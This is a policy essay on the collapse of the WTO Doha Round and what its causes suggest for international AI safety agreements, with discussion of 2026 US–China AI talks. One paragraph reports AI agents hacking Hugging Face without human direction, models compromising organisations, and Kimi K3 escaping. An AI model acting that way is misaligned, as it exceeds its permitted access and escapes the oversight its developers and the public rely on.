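WTO members promise a maximum tariff for each product, called the bound rate, and often charge less. The Doha formulas would have lowered these bound rates. The safeguard would have let developing countries temporarily raise their tariffs again if imports surged or prices fell. According to a WTO explanation reprinted by GHY Tradelines (2008), members had already agreed that the safeguard should exist and more or less agreed on how it should normally work. They were stuck on whether a country facing a surge could raise a tariff above its pre-Doha bound rate.

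For example, a country's tariff ceiling on rice might be 80% and fall to 60% under the Doha formula. Negotiators largely agreed that the country could raise its tariff back to 80% if imports surged, but they disagreed over whether it could go to 95% or 110%. If a product was exempt from any cut, its old and new ceilings would be the same, so a country already charging the maximum could use the safeguard only by going above the old ceiling.

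The trigger is the level imports must reach, relative to their average over the previous three years, before a country may act. The table lists the main proposals for going above the old ceiling, as they applied to a developing country such as India.

| Proposal | Trigger | Extra duty allowed above the old ceiling | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm chair's draft, 10 July | 110% | 15 points, or 15% of the current ceiling if higher | 2 to 6 in any period |
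| Lamy's page, 25 July, on which the United States insisted | 140%, and normally only if prices were falling too | The same | 2.5% of tariff lines in any year |
| Joint statement by about 100 developing countries, 27 July | 110% | 30 points, or 30% of the current ceiling | 7% of tariff lines |
| India's offer among the seven | 115% | 25% to 30% on products exempt from cuts | Not reported |
| Lamy's second draft, 28 July | No number, but proof of "demonstrable harm" | In proportion to the harm | No fixed limit |

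The joint statement asked for more generous treatment for small economies and the least developed countries. For a country with 700 farm tariff lines, which are single entries in its list of products, Lamy's limit would have covered about 17 products, while the joint statement's limit would have covered 49. *Trade* (Raja, 2008) gives the terms of the joint statement, and *Safeguards deal rift jeopardises Doha trade talks* (Kanth, 2008) gives India's offer.

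The gap between 115% and 140% was hard to settle by compromise because the two triggers would create different kinds of safeguard. The base is an average of the previous three years, so imports that grow steadily by 5% a year are at about 110% of it. Steady growth of a little over 7% a year is enough to pass 115%, while passing 140% would take about 19% a year or a sudden jump. Exporters could reasonably fear that a low trigger would let countries punish ordinary growth in trade. The South Centre cited a study of rice in Nepal as evidence that a surge of 7% or 8% can wipe out local producers. That is thin evidence for a rule covering dozens of countries, but it explains why India's allies thought a 140% trigger would come too late.

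They also thought it hypocritical, because since the Uruguay Round the EU had been able to use an older farm safeguard on 539 tariff lines and the United States on 189, with triggers as low as 105%. Lamy's one-page text would have phased out that safeguard within seven years.

Over the weekend the pressure was on India, which the press portrayed as the obstacle. The joint statement on Sunday evening changed that. On Monday, the United States attacked India and China in front of the full membership, and the seven then negotiated until 2.30 in the morning. Lamy offered his second draft, which had no triggers. Nath accepted it as a basis for talks, although some of his allies disliked having to prove harm before they could act. The Americans refused it, and on Tuesday evening Lamy told members that the meeting had failed.

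By Lamy's count, as reported by the Foreign Policy Association, members had made progress on 18 of 20 topics when the 19th, the safeguard, ended the talks. In his *Report to the Trade Negotiations Committee* (2008), Crawford Falconer, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the farm negotiations, said that he had texts ready on export subsidies, food aid and several other subjects but kept them on his hard drive. He thought that if he asked members after the collapse to confirm compromises they had been willing to accept in the final bargaining, they might withdraw them. In a single undertaking, agreement on one subject lasts only as long as members have hope of agreeing on the others.

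### Was the safeguard really the problem?

In *The special safeguard fiasco in the WTO*, Robert Wolfe (2009), a Canadian specialist on the WTO, blames poor preparation. He writes that the safeguard first appeared in a Doha text in 2004, but ministers had never discussed its principles or commercial effects before July 2008. Negotiators still disagreed about what it was for, which products it should cover and how it would work. With so little preparation, ministers took incompatible positions, and Wolfe warned that members might find it hard to back down later. In VoxEU's *The botched Doha Round negotiations on a Special Safeguard Mechanism*, the economist Robert Baldwin describes how ministers in Hong Kong in 2005 gave developing countries a right to a safeguard with price and quantity triggers, but left the details for later.

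Falconer disagreed, writing that the impasse was political and that it would be an illusion to think technical work could resolve it. The question was whether countries could go above their old ceilings at all, and on what terms.

The two accounts partly overlap. More preparation would not have removed the conflict between exporters and countries with millions of poor farmers, but it would have exposed the conflict earlier, among officials instead of ministers. Wolfe's account better fits the speed of the collapse, while Falconer's better fits members' continued failure to settle the safeguard after many more years of technical work.

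Some delegates suspected that the United States was using the safeguard as a pretext to avoid talks about its cotton subsidies. It had good reason to avoid them, since Congress had passed a generous farm bill in May and cotton states were largely Republican. Cotton came later on the agenda, and the talks ended before anyone had seriously negotiated on it. The suspicion is plausible but unproven. Even with a deal on the safeguard, the meeting might have stalled on another issue. Falconer counted three or four potential deal-breakers, including cotton.

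### Rival explanations for the whole round

Susan Schwab, who led the American side in July 2008 as US Trade Representative, later wrote in *After Doha* (Foreign Affairs) that the round was doomed and that governments should salvage what they could. She argued that the single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, was meant to encourage hard choices but let individual countries act as spoilers or ride free on others' concessions. The economist Paul Collier had already made a broader argument in *Why the WTO is Deadlocked* (2006). He wrote that GATT worked because it was purely an organisation for bargaining, and that bargaining became much harder with more members and more subjects. In his view, the poorest countries have nothing to bargain with, many developing countries are used to receiving transfers instead of making deals, and the cross-sector deals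 that could still benefit everyone need new rules that many members don't want.

The package rule and members' vetoes only partly explain why the round stalled. The package rule did turn a failure on one subject into a failure on all of them. But in July 2008, the seven main players failed to agree among themselves and never put a finished text to the other members, so nobody had to use a veto in a formal meeting. After 2011, members loosened the package and finished a few smaller agreements separately, but Manak's *WTO Members Kick the Can Down the Road, Again* described farm trade as still "intractable" at the 2024 Abu Dhabi conference. A government with protected farmers has little reason to open its farm markets if it gets nothing elsewhere in return, so negotiating subjects separately removed an incentive as well as an obstacle.

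By 2008 China, India and Brazil had risen far enough that the United States and the European Union could no longer settle a round between themselves. The political scientist Amrita Narlikar argued in *New Powers in the Club* (2010) that the WTO had brought these rising powers into its inner circle unusually quickly, and that this made deadlock more likely.

Schwab's explanation centers on how the talks classified countries. The draft texts set lighter obligations for developing countries than for developed ones, and gave most developing countries further exceptions. China, India and Brazil were classed as developing, alongside far poorer countries. In Foreign Affairs, she quotes an African ambassador who described this as "the elephants hiding behind the mice". She estimates that the 2008 package would have let India shield almost 90% of its farm trade from tariff cuts.

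Schwab was defending her own side's conduct, and the events of July 2008 don't fully fit her account. Brazil, one of the elephants, wanted the deal and asked for another day of talks after the others had given up. About 100 countries, most of them small, supported India's position on the safeguard. China said it had offered to cut the industrial tariffs it actually charged by about 30%. The United States offered to cap its trade-distorting farm subsidies at $14.5 billion a year, far below the $48 billion it was allowed but about twice the $7 billion to $8 billion it was spending. Nath said he would accept a cut of one dollar. The rise of the new powers explains why Washington and Brussels could no longer impose a package, but it does much less to explain why the package on the table was so unattractive.

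**Too little to gain.** In 2010, the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Woan Foong Wong of the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the tariff formulas of July 2008 would raise world output by $63 billion, or 0.1%. World trade would rise by $183 billion, less than half the value of trade between the United States and Canada. Extra cuts in some industries, freer trade in services and simpler customs procedures would bring the gain to $283 billion, or about 0.5%, but members were unlikely to agree to all that. Schwab quotes these figures to argue that the deal was no longer worth saving. Critics on the other side also thought the gains were too small. The Pardee Center at Boston University noted that the deals on offer gave developing countries very little market access and asked them to give up policies that richer countries had once used to develop.

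The gains were small for two reasons. Many governments charged tariffs well below their ceilings, so even a large cut in a ceiling might not lower the actual tariff. Governments could also choose which products to exempt. Exporters therefore could not tell which foreign markets would open, while farmers and manufacturers at home could see what they stood to lose. This made the deal hard for ministers to defend.

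Lower tariff ceilings are worth something even if tariffs don't fall, because they stop governments from raising tariffs above them later. Estimates based on new trade alone leave out this benefit. But it is hard to imagine businesses lobbying for it, and I know of nothing in the record that contradicts the basic claim that too few of them wanted the deal.

Countries that could not get what they wanted in Geneva could get some of it through regional trade deals. The number of bilateral and regional trade agreements roughly doubled in the round's first ten years, to more than 200, and the Bush administration alone concluded deals covering 17 countries. Exporters that paid no duty under these agreements had little reason to support a general tariff cut, because it would take away their advantage over competitors that still paid.

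It is hard to test whether regional deals stalled the Doha Round. Governments turned to regional deals because Doha was failing, but having that alternative was also part of why it failed. During the Uruguay Round, the United States was negotiating a regional deal with Canada and Mexico, and that did not stop the round. Regional deals also don't work for farm subsidies, the subject that caused the most trouble. A government can cut a tariff for one partner alone, but it can't do the same with a cotton subsidy, which lowers prices for everybody. Governments therefore settled easier subjects in regional deals, while the hard ones stayed in the Doha talks.

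Two problems of timing probably mattered in July 2008. The special procedure by which Congress approved trade deals without amending them had expired in June 2007, so other governments feared having to make concessions twice, first to American negotiators and then to Congress. India also had an election due by May 2009. But the main players still gave up in 2011, when those problems had gone or changed, and with so many governments involved, one of them nearly always has an election coming up.

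The most convincing explanation is that the package offered little to the people who would have had to fight for it, while a government that walked away kept everything it had won in earlier rounds. Because the round was a single undertaking, in which nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, failure on one subject blocked agreement on the rest. The rise of new powers mattered mainly because it increased the number of governments that could refuse a deal without serious loss.

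### Which causes would carry over to AI talks

States could refuse an AI safety agreement with almost as little loss as they could refuse a Doha deal. A state that declines to sign keeps its own laws and its developers' freedom. It may suffer if a poorly controlled model causes a disaster, but states that signed would suffer too, so the risk gives it no special reason to join. To bring states in as they did at the end of the Uruguay Round, the main powers would need something valuable to withhold from those that stay out, such as advanced chips or access to their markets.

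Issue linkage and its dangers would also carry over to AI safety talks. Many governments have no frontier developers and would gain little directly from promising to test models. They might ask for computing power or technical help in return, which seems fair. But if the promise and the help are in one package and every state has a veto, a dispute over the help can block the testing. The example with X, Y and Z suggests linking issues among the states whose consent is essential and keeping other bargains separate from that deal.

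Wolfe's complaint about preparation is the one AI negotiators could most easily act on. A compute threshold is a trigger like the 140% in Lamy's draft, and the published proposals already differ widely. If officials have not settled whether a threshold should catch the few most dangerous models or slow the whole field, ministers will end up arguing about a number that stands for two different policies.

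Large emerging economies, which Schwab calls elephants, are less of a problem for an AI agreement because it can attach duties to models instead of countries. A developer training above the threshold would have the same obligations in Shanghai as in San Francisco. China would still be large enough to refuse, but it could not seek lighter obligations by grouping itself with poorer countries.

The disputes over old tariff ceilings and subsidy caps are specific to farm trade. Governments had made most of the easy tariff cuts in eight earlier rounds, leaving the protections that farmers had defended for fifty years. AI talks start with almost no binding rules, so some easy early steps are probably still available. The expected gain is also harder to measure. Doha's was put at 0.1% of world output, while an AI agreement would lower the chance of a disaster whose likelihood governments judge very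 differently. Governments that think such a disaster unlikely will see what Doha's ministers saw, a definite loss at home and a doubtful benefit abroad.

Of the obstacles to the Doha Round, regional deals apply least to AI safety talks. A preferential trade deal is valuable partly because it excludes others, so its members have a reason to resist a wider one. If the United States and China agreed to test their most capable models before release, other countries would be safer too, and neither government would lose anything if a third joined.

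## Agreements on one issue at a time

The Doha Round was a single undertaking, but paragraph 47 of its 2001 declaration allowed WTO members to put an agreement into effect early, provided they took it into account when judging the overall balance of the round. They hardly used this option for ten years because governments preferred to keep their concessions as bargaining chips. In December 2011, with the round stalled, ministers agreed to look for subjects on which they could make progress and to settle those first. Members then concluded agreements on customs procedures in 2013, farm export subsidies in 2015 and some fishing subsidies in 2022.

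### What separation gains and costs

Suppose a round has 20 subjects and members have a 95% chance of settling each one. If nothing counts until everything is settled, the chance of getting any result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If members can conclude a separate agreement on each subject, they should expect to settle 19. Members were in roughly this position in July 2008, when they had made progress on 18 of 20 topics but the talks ended without agreement on any of them.

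But members may be 95% likely to settle a subject only because those who lose on it expect to gain on another, which is the purpose of issue linkage. If half of the 20 subjects depend on such trades, and negotiating them separately cuts the chance of settling each to 10%, members should expect to finish ten or eleven. On average that still beats a 36% chance of finishing all 20, but the unfinished subjects will include most of those on which governments are far apart.

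States can reach an agreement on a single issue if every state whose consent matters gains from it, or if the losses are small enough for negotiators to make up within that issue by offering time, money or exemptions.

### Customs procedures

Trade facilitation is the diplomats' term for getting goods across borders with less paperwork and delay. In the 1990s, the EU pushed for talks on it and on investment, competition policy and government procurement. WTO members kept only trade facilitation when they cut the Doha agenda in 2004.

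Trade facilitation was an unusually easy subject because a country that halves the time a container spends in port makes its own imports cheaper and its own exports more competitive, even if no other country does the same. Treasuries have to pay for computers and training, and officials who make money from delays lose income. Under the Trade Facilitation Agreement, members must publish their customs rules, tell importers in advance how they will classify a product, process documents before the goods arrive and limit fees to roughly what the service costs.

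Poorer members worried about promising things they could not afford and then losing a dispute over them. So the negotiators let each developing country sort the duties into three groups for itself:

- Category A duties begin when the agreement takes effect, or a year later for the least developed countries.
- Category B duties begin on a later date that the country chooses.
- Category C duties also begin later, and only after the country has received outside help to carry them out.

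Rich countries had to apply everything at once. A developing country might publish its fees immediately, begin early processing of documents three years later, and wait for a donor to pay for a single website where traders can submit all their forms. A government that expects to miss a date can ask for more time, and it automatically gets a first extension of up to 18 months, or up to three years if it is among the least developed countries. All countries take on the same duties, though their dates differ.

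WTO members concluded the customs agreement in Bali in December 2013 as part of a small package with some farm and development texts. India wanted protection for its programme of buying grain at fixed prices and storing it for the poor, which risked breaking the limits on farm subsidies. Members promised not to bring disputes against existing programmes while they looked for a permanent solution, which they hoped to find by 2017. Cuba, backed by Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, held up the final text over the American trade embargo. Then in July 2014 India blocked the formal adoption of the customs agreement, complaining that the talks on food stocks had made no progress. India gave way in November, after members confirmed that the protection would last until they found a solution, however long that took. The agreement took effect in February 2017, once two thirds of members had accepted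 it.

The agreement has increased trade, but by less than forecast. The WTO's World Trade Report 2015 predicted that full implementation would cut trade costs by an average of 14.3% and raise world exports by between $750 billion and more than $1 trillion a year. In 2023, WTO economists estimated that the agreement had increased trade by about $231 billion. Farm trade had grown by about 5%, and the farm exports of the least developed countries by 17%, probably because food spoils while it waits at a border. Many countries had not yet carried out all their commitments, which explains part of the gap between the forecast and the estimate. But governments that were already reforming their customs services probably signed up earliest, so the estimate may include gains from reforms they would have made anyway.

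The estimated increase from agreeing on this easy subject is still larger than the $183 billion that economists at the Peterson Institute had expected from the Doha Round's tariff formulas, which ministers fought over for years.

### Farm export subsidies

An export subsidy pays farmers to sell abroad for less than they charge at home, which pushes down prices for farmers in other countries. The EU, by far the biggest user, spent more than €10 billion a year on these subsidies in the early 1990s. In Hong Kong in 2005, ministers agreed to end them by 2013, but only as part of a complete farm deal. The draft farm deal of 2008 included the same promise, but members never adopted it.

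In Nairobi in December 2015, ministers adopted much the same idea as a separate decision. Rich countries had to give up their remaining rights to export subsidies immediately, though a few, including Canada, Norway and Switzerland, could keep some for dairy and processed food until 2020. Developing countries had until the end of 2018, and longer for subsidies on transport and marketing costs. Ministers also set an 18-month limit on repayment of government-backed export credits, which the United States in particular used.

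By then the EU had reformed its farm policy and stopped paying export subsidies, so it was giving up a right it no longer used. The decision was still useful, because it stops governments from bringing the subsidies back the next time farm prices fall. But the EU had once hoped to exchange the end of export subsidies for better access to other countries' markets, and it got little in return in Nairobi. The deal also did not help with the larger subsidies that governments pay farmers whether or not they export, and members have not agreed on those since.

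### Fishing subsidies

Fishing has more in common with AI risk than customs procedures do, because one country's fleet can empty waters that others depend on. If only one government stops subsidising its boats, it mostly leaves more fish for its neighbours' boats. That gives every government a reason to wait for the others, and the talks on fishing subsidies lasted from 2001 to 2022.

World Trade Organization members reached the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies by narrowing its scope. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks unless the government is taking steps to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Hardly any government wanted to defend subsidies for illegal fishing. Negotiators left out general payments for fuel, engines and new boats, which had let fleets grow too large. The fisheries economist Rashid Sumaila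 and colleagues estimated that governments spent about $35 billion on fishing subsidies in 2018, about $22 billion of which increased fleets' capacity to catch fish.

The WTO's fisheries subsidies agreement includes a deadline meant to keep up pressure for comprehensive rules. The agreement took effect in September 2025 and will lapse in September 2029 unless members adopt those rules by then or the General Council decides otherwise. The deadline gives states that value the existing rules a reason to negotiate the rest. It also gives hold-outs leverage, because the General Council works by consensus and a single state can block an extension. A state that never cared about the existing rules loses nothing if they lapse. In Yaoundé in 2026, ministers agreed only to keep talking.

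### Washington and Beijing, 2026

The United States and China have also begun with the easier AI issues, and they have moved much faster. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the discussions on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making them more pragmatic. Trump and Xi talked about a regular dialogue but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In July a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI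 consensus*, 2026).

That summer gave both governments reasons to hurry. In July some 700 OpenAI agents, acting without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists this among incidents in which models acted beyond the limits of their tests. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations in the same month, and Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 also caused incidents. Meanwhile, relations were getting worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, or training one model on another's output. China called the charge groundless.

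On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had established a dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. It seemed at first to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September. Late that night the White House published a list of results, and Beijing published its own the next day.

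*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese statements, which contain the same two commitments. The governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout.

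Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. So nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the attack on Hugging Face would have required a call to Beijing, or whether Kimi K3's escape would have required a call to Washington.

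Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, said the channel needs named contacts, a classification of incidents and procedures for emergencies. These are easy to write down and would make the promise much more useful. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that companies have no part in the plan, which may matter more. An AI company will usually know about an accident in its own laboratory before its government does, and the government cannot warn others until it learns of the accident. Lim and Kok also recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

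The AI talks are also linked to trade. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the same summit produced the AI channel, a two-month extension of a tariff truce, work on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods, and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Neither government publicly made the AI steps conditional on the others. But the same officials handle both subjects, and a breakdown over tariffs could easily stop the AI meetings. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over a different issue, American arms sales to Taiwan.

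In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent was more modest on 10 November, telling an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his remarks and notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

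Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, because a general could approve an offensive and leave every individual strike to machines.

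According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva were working against a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, since an unwritten principle about major operations requires Washington to give up almost nothing. The principle still has some use because either leader can quote it to the other in a crisis, and officials could turn it into a text if their leaders wanted one. The next chance to do so is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

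### A framework first, protocols later

No treaty backs these steps, and there is no plan for what comes next. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas object to states writing separate treaties on isolated problems without creating a process for writing more. They propose a framework convention on AI instead.

States build a framework convention in two steps. First they agree on a parent treaty with general aims, broad duties and permanent bodies, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. The duties are vague but binding from the start. The parties then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties with specific duties on one part of the subject. As a rule, only states that have joined the parent treaty can join a protocol. To protect the ozone layer, states signed a general convention in Vienna in 1985, and two years later they agreed in Montreal on a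 protocol with dates for cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals. For climate change, they adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have achieved little. They recommend a hybrid treaty that would have a wide scope, set firm duties where states already agree, and leave disputed points to protocols. Their model is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for shipping waste and left the question of who pays for damage until later. They do not think the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention can do this, because it has exceptions for private companies, national security and work done before a model's release, and outside states can join only if all the parties agree.

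For AI, a hybrid might combine a firm duty to report incidents with a general promise to test dangerous models, and leave thresholds and inspections to protocols. It would give states that build no frontier models a seat in all later talks. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that a framework can limit states' freedom to pick different negotiating partners for each issue. Small countries would like that limit, but Washington and Beijing probably would not, because they can already talk to each other without other countries.

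Much depends on how the parties adopt later rules. The ozone protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party. The parties have preferred consensus, but they know a vote is possible. The parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they have had to work by consensus for three decades. If the parties to an AI framework also failed to agree on voting rules, each new protocol would face the kind of veto that stopped the Doha Round.

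### Do the hard topics lose their leverage?

The main objection to this kind of sequencing is that it uses up the easy concessions. A government that badly wants a deal on the easy topic might compromise on the hard one to get it, but it loses that incentive once the deal is done.

In 2014 India blocked the customs agreement because it expected to lose its influence once the agreement passed, and it was largely right. Members confirmed the temporary protection for its food stocks, but they missed the 2017 target for a permanent solution and have not found one since. The parties to the Basel Convention also left liability for a later protocol. They adopted it in 1999, but more than twenty years later too few states had ratified it for it to take effect.

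The objection assumes the leverage would have worked, but from 2001 to 2011 members kept everything in one package and settled neither the easy subjects nor the hard ones. An easy topic also gives little leverage if the other side does not want it much. China would not accept limits on its AI industry in order to get an incident hotline, so Washington gave up no leverage by agreeing to the hotline first.

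A government can lose leverage when it negotiates separately over something the other side wants, which for China is advanced American chips. According to AsiaOne, Washington kept chip controls and military AI apart in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. Separating the issues made a modest agreement easier. But if Washington later relaxed its chip controls as part of a tariff deal, it would have much less to offer in exchange for an agreement on AI development.

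### Which AI topics can stand alone

Of four likely topics, incident notice can stand alone most easily, followed by shared testing, protection of model weights and limits on development.

**Incident notice** helps every state that receives a warning, and the sender mostly risks embarrassment, so an agreement on it can stand without concessions on other issues. Nuclear accidents are the obvious precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later states opened a convention on early notification for signature, which the Soviet Union signed. It took effect a month after that. Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, so a government that kept quiet about a large accident could expect its neighbours to find out. Governments lack that advantage with AI, because a model that escapes inside a company's network may leave no trace abroad. Notice of AI incidents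 will therefore be reliable only if each country also makes its own companies report.

**Shared testing** covers several topics. Exchanging test methods is like customs reform, because a better test helps a government check its own companies whatever the other government does. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon are an exception, because a good one contains information about building the weapon. Exchanging results is harder because a rival could learn from them how strong a model is and where it fails. A duty to test before release is harder still, because it delays products and would need verification, as each side will suspect the other of running lax tests. Governments can exchange methods first, and Bessent's remarks suggest they will.

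**Protection of model weights** may be only partly a shared interest. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Neither government wants criminals to steal a dangerous one, so a promise to guard laboratories against third parties might work as a separate agreement. But Washington's main complaint is that Chinese companies copy American models, and a promise to stop copying would mostly benefit the country that is ahead. Several Chinese developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and a strict rule would end that. In 2015, while Washington was threatening sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Within a few years, American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. Beijing would probably want something in return this time, most likely chips.

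**Limits on development** can hardly be negotiated on their own. Each side would give up something it values highly, and would be even worse off if the other cheated. An equal cap on training compute would also tend to preserve the American lead, and Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Trump has rejected calls to slow down and, as the German Marshall Fund noted, wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Negotiators would have to combine the cap with some benefit for China and inspections to detect cheating. That package would still be much smaller than the Doha Round's. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar deal in 1972, when they limited missile defences and offensive missiles together because Washington refused to limit defences alone. Looser chip controls are the obvious benefit to offer China, but the Commerce Department tightened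 those controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

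## How plurilateral trade agreements form and how they fared

When WTO members negotiate one issue at a time, any member can still block any issue. A plurilateral agreement gets around this by letting unwilling governments stay out. Hoekman and colleagues think it would also reduce objections, since a government that is only nervous or indifferent has little reason to veto rules that won't bind it. Of the four main attempts since the 1990s, two produced agreements still in force, and two stalled in 2016 without a final text.

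### Open and closed agreements

In an open plurilateral agreement, only the participants take on obligations, but they extend the benefits to every WTO member under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. In a closed agreement, the participants give the benefits only to one another.

An open tariff agreement needs hardly any permission from other members. Each participant writes its new promises into its schedule, the list of commitments it keeps on file at the WTO. Other members have three months to object, and they must explain how the change erodes their rights or imposes duties on them. This case is hard to make against a tariff cut that helps their own exporters. A closed agreement departs from MFN, so it needs the consensus of all members to enter Annex 4 of the WTO Agreement. Recent agreements on investment and e-commerce have not obtained that consensus.

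*Plurilateralism and the New Geoeconomics of International Law* (Collins, 2025) uses "open" in another sense, to describe agreements that newcomers can join. Such an agreement can still reserve its benefits for members, as the WTO's agreement on government procurement does.

### How much trade is enough

Suppose a group of countries abolishes its tariffs on some product. Exporters around the world gain 100, divided among countries in proportion to their share of trade in the product. The cut costs the participating countries 80 in lost revenue and harm to the industries that the tariffs protected.

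- If the participants have 90% of the trade, their exporters gain 90. The group comes out 10 ahead and makes the cut. Outsiders gain 10 and give nothing.
- If the participants have 70% of the trade, their exporters gain 70. The group would lose 10, so it leaves its tariffs alone, although the world as a whole would have gained 20.

The group breaks even at 80% of the trade, which is the critical mass in this example. If the cut cost 30, the group would need only 30%. The example keeps the total gains and costs fixed. In reality, a smaller group would open fewer markets, so both would shrink, but outsiders would still take a larger share of the gains.

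A group with 70% of the trade might do better with a closed agreement. The group's exporters would keep their 70 and win some of the 30 that outsiders would have gained under an open one. Winning a third of that 30 would be enough to break even, but the agreement would cost the group more if the best suppliers were outside, because its buyers would pay higher prices.

Each government would still prefer to be an outsider. A country with 5% of the trade gains 5 whether it joins or not, as long as the others go ahead. Negotiators therefore often agree that nobody has to cut anything until enough countries have joined. Slides from a workshop held by APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, discuss the 90% target of the WTO's technology agreement as a response to countries staying out. Under a 90% threshold, any country with more than a tenth of the trade knows the deal will fail without it,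 but smaller countries can still wait.

### The Information Technology Agreement

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) is an open agreement and the clearest success. In Singapore in December 1996, 29 governments, counting the EU's 15 members separately, promised to abolish tariffs on computers, telephone equipment, semiconductors, the machines that make semiconductors, software and scientific instruments, but not consumer electronics. Trade in these products was worth nearly $600 billion a year, about a tenth of world goods trade, according to the WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997). Participants would phase out the tariffs in four equal steps from July 1997 to January 2000, though seven of them, including India, Korea and Malaysia, could take until 2005 for a few products.

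Under the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), the tariff cuts would begin only if participants with "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in the products had accepted by 1 April 1997. SUNS (1997), a news service that follows trade talks from the developing countries' side, reported that the European Community had been the main party insisting on this threshold. The 29 participants in Singapore accounted for about 83% of that trade.

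By 26 March eleven more governments had joined, bringing the total to 92.5% of the trade. According to WTO figures for 1995, the United States, the European Community and Japan each had more than a tenth of the trade, so the deal would have been in danger if any of them had stayed out. Malaysia had between 4% and 5%, about half of what the eleven added. It was trying to attract American technology companies to a new business zone, and SUNS thought it was joining to avoid sending them a "wrong signal".

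The participants had planned to extend the list of products by January 1999, but did not do so until 2015. Meanwhile, the list became outdated. When flat screens could show both a computer's output and television, the EU taxed some of them as televisions, and the United States, Japan and Taiwan won a WTO case in 2010 to stop it. Talks on a longer list began in 2012 and kept breaking down, largely over products that China wanted to leave out. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping settled most of that dispute in Beijing in November 2014, and the other participants finished the deal the following year. It added 201 products, including touch screens and satellite navigation equipment, with trade worth about $1.3 trillion a year, or 7% of world trade, according to Space War's *WTO strikes 'landmark' deal to cut tariffs on IT products* (2015).

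Disputes over the original 1996 list have also dragged on. At a committee meeting on 19 November 2026, participants were still trying to agree on how to classify some of its products, and several complained that Egypt was charging an extra 10% on mobile phones (WTO, *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement*, 2026).

By the WTO's count, exports of the products on the original list rose from about $549 billion in 1996 to about $1.7 trillion in 2015. That is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because world goods trade also roughly tripled over those years. Prices of computers and chips fell steeply, so the number of machines sold grew much faster than their value. But better chipmaking probably explains much of the price drop.

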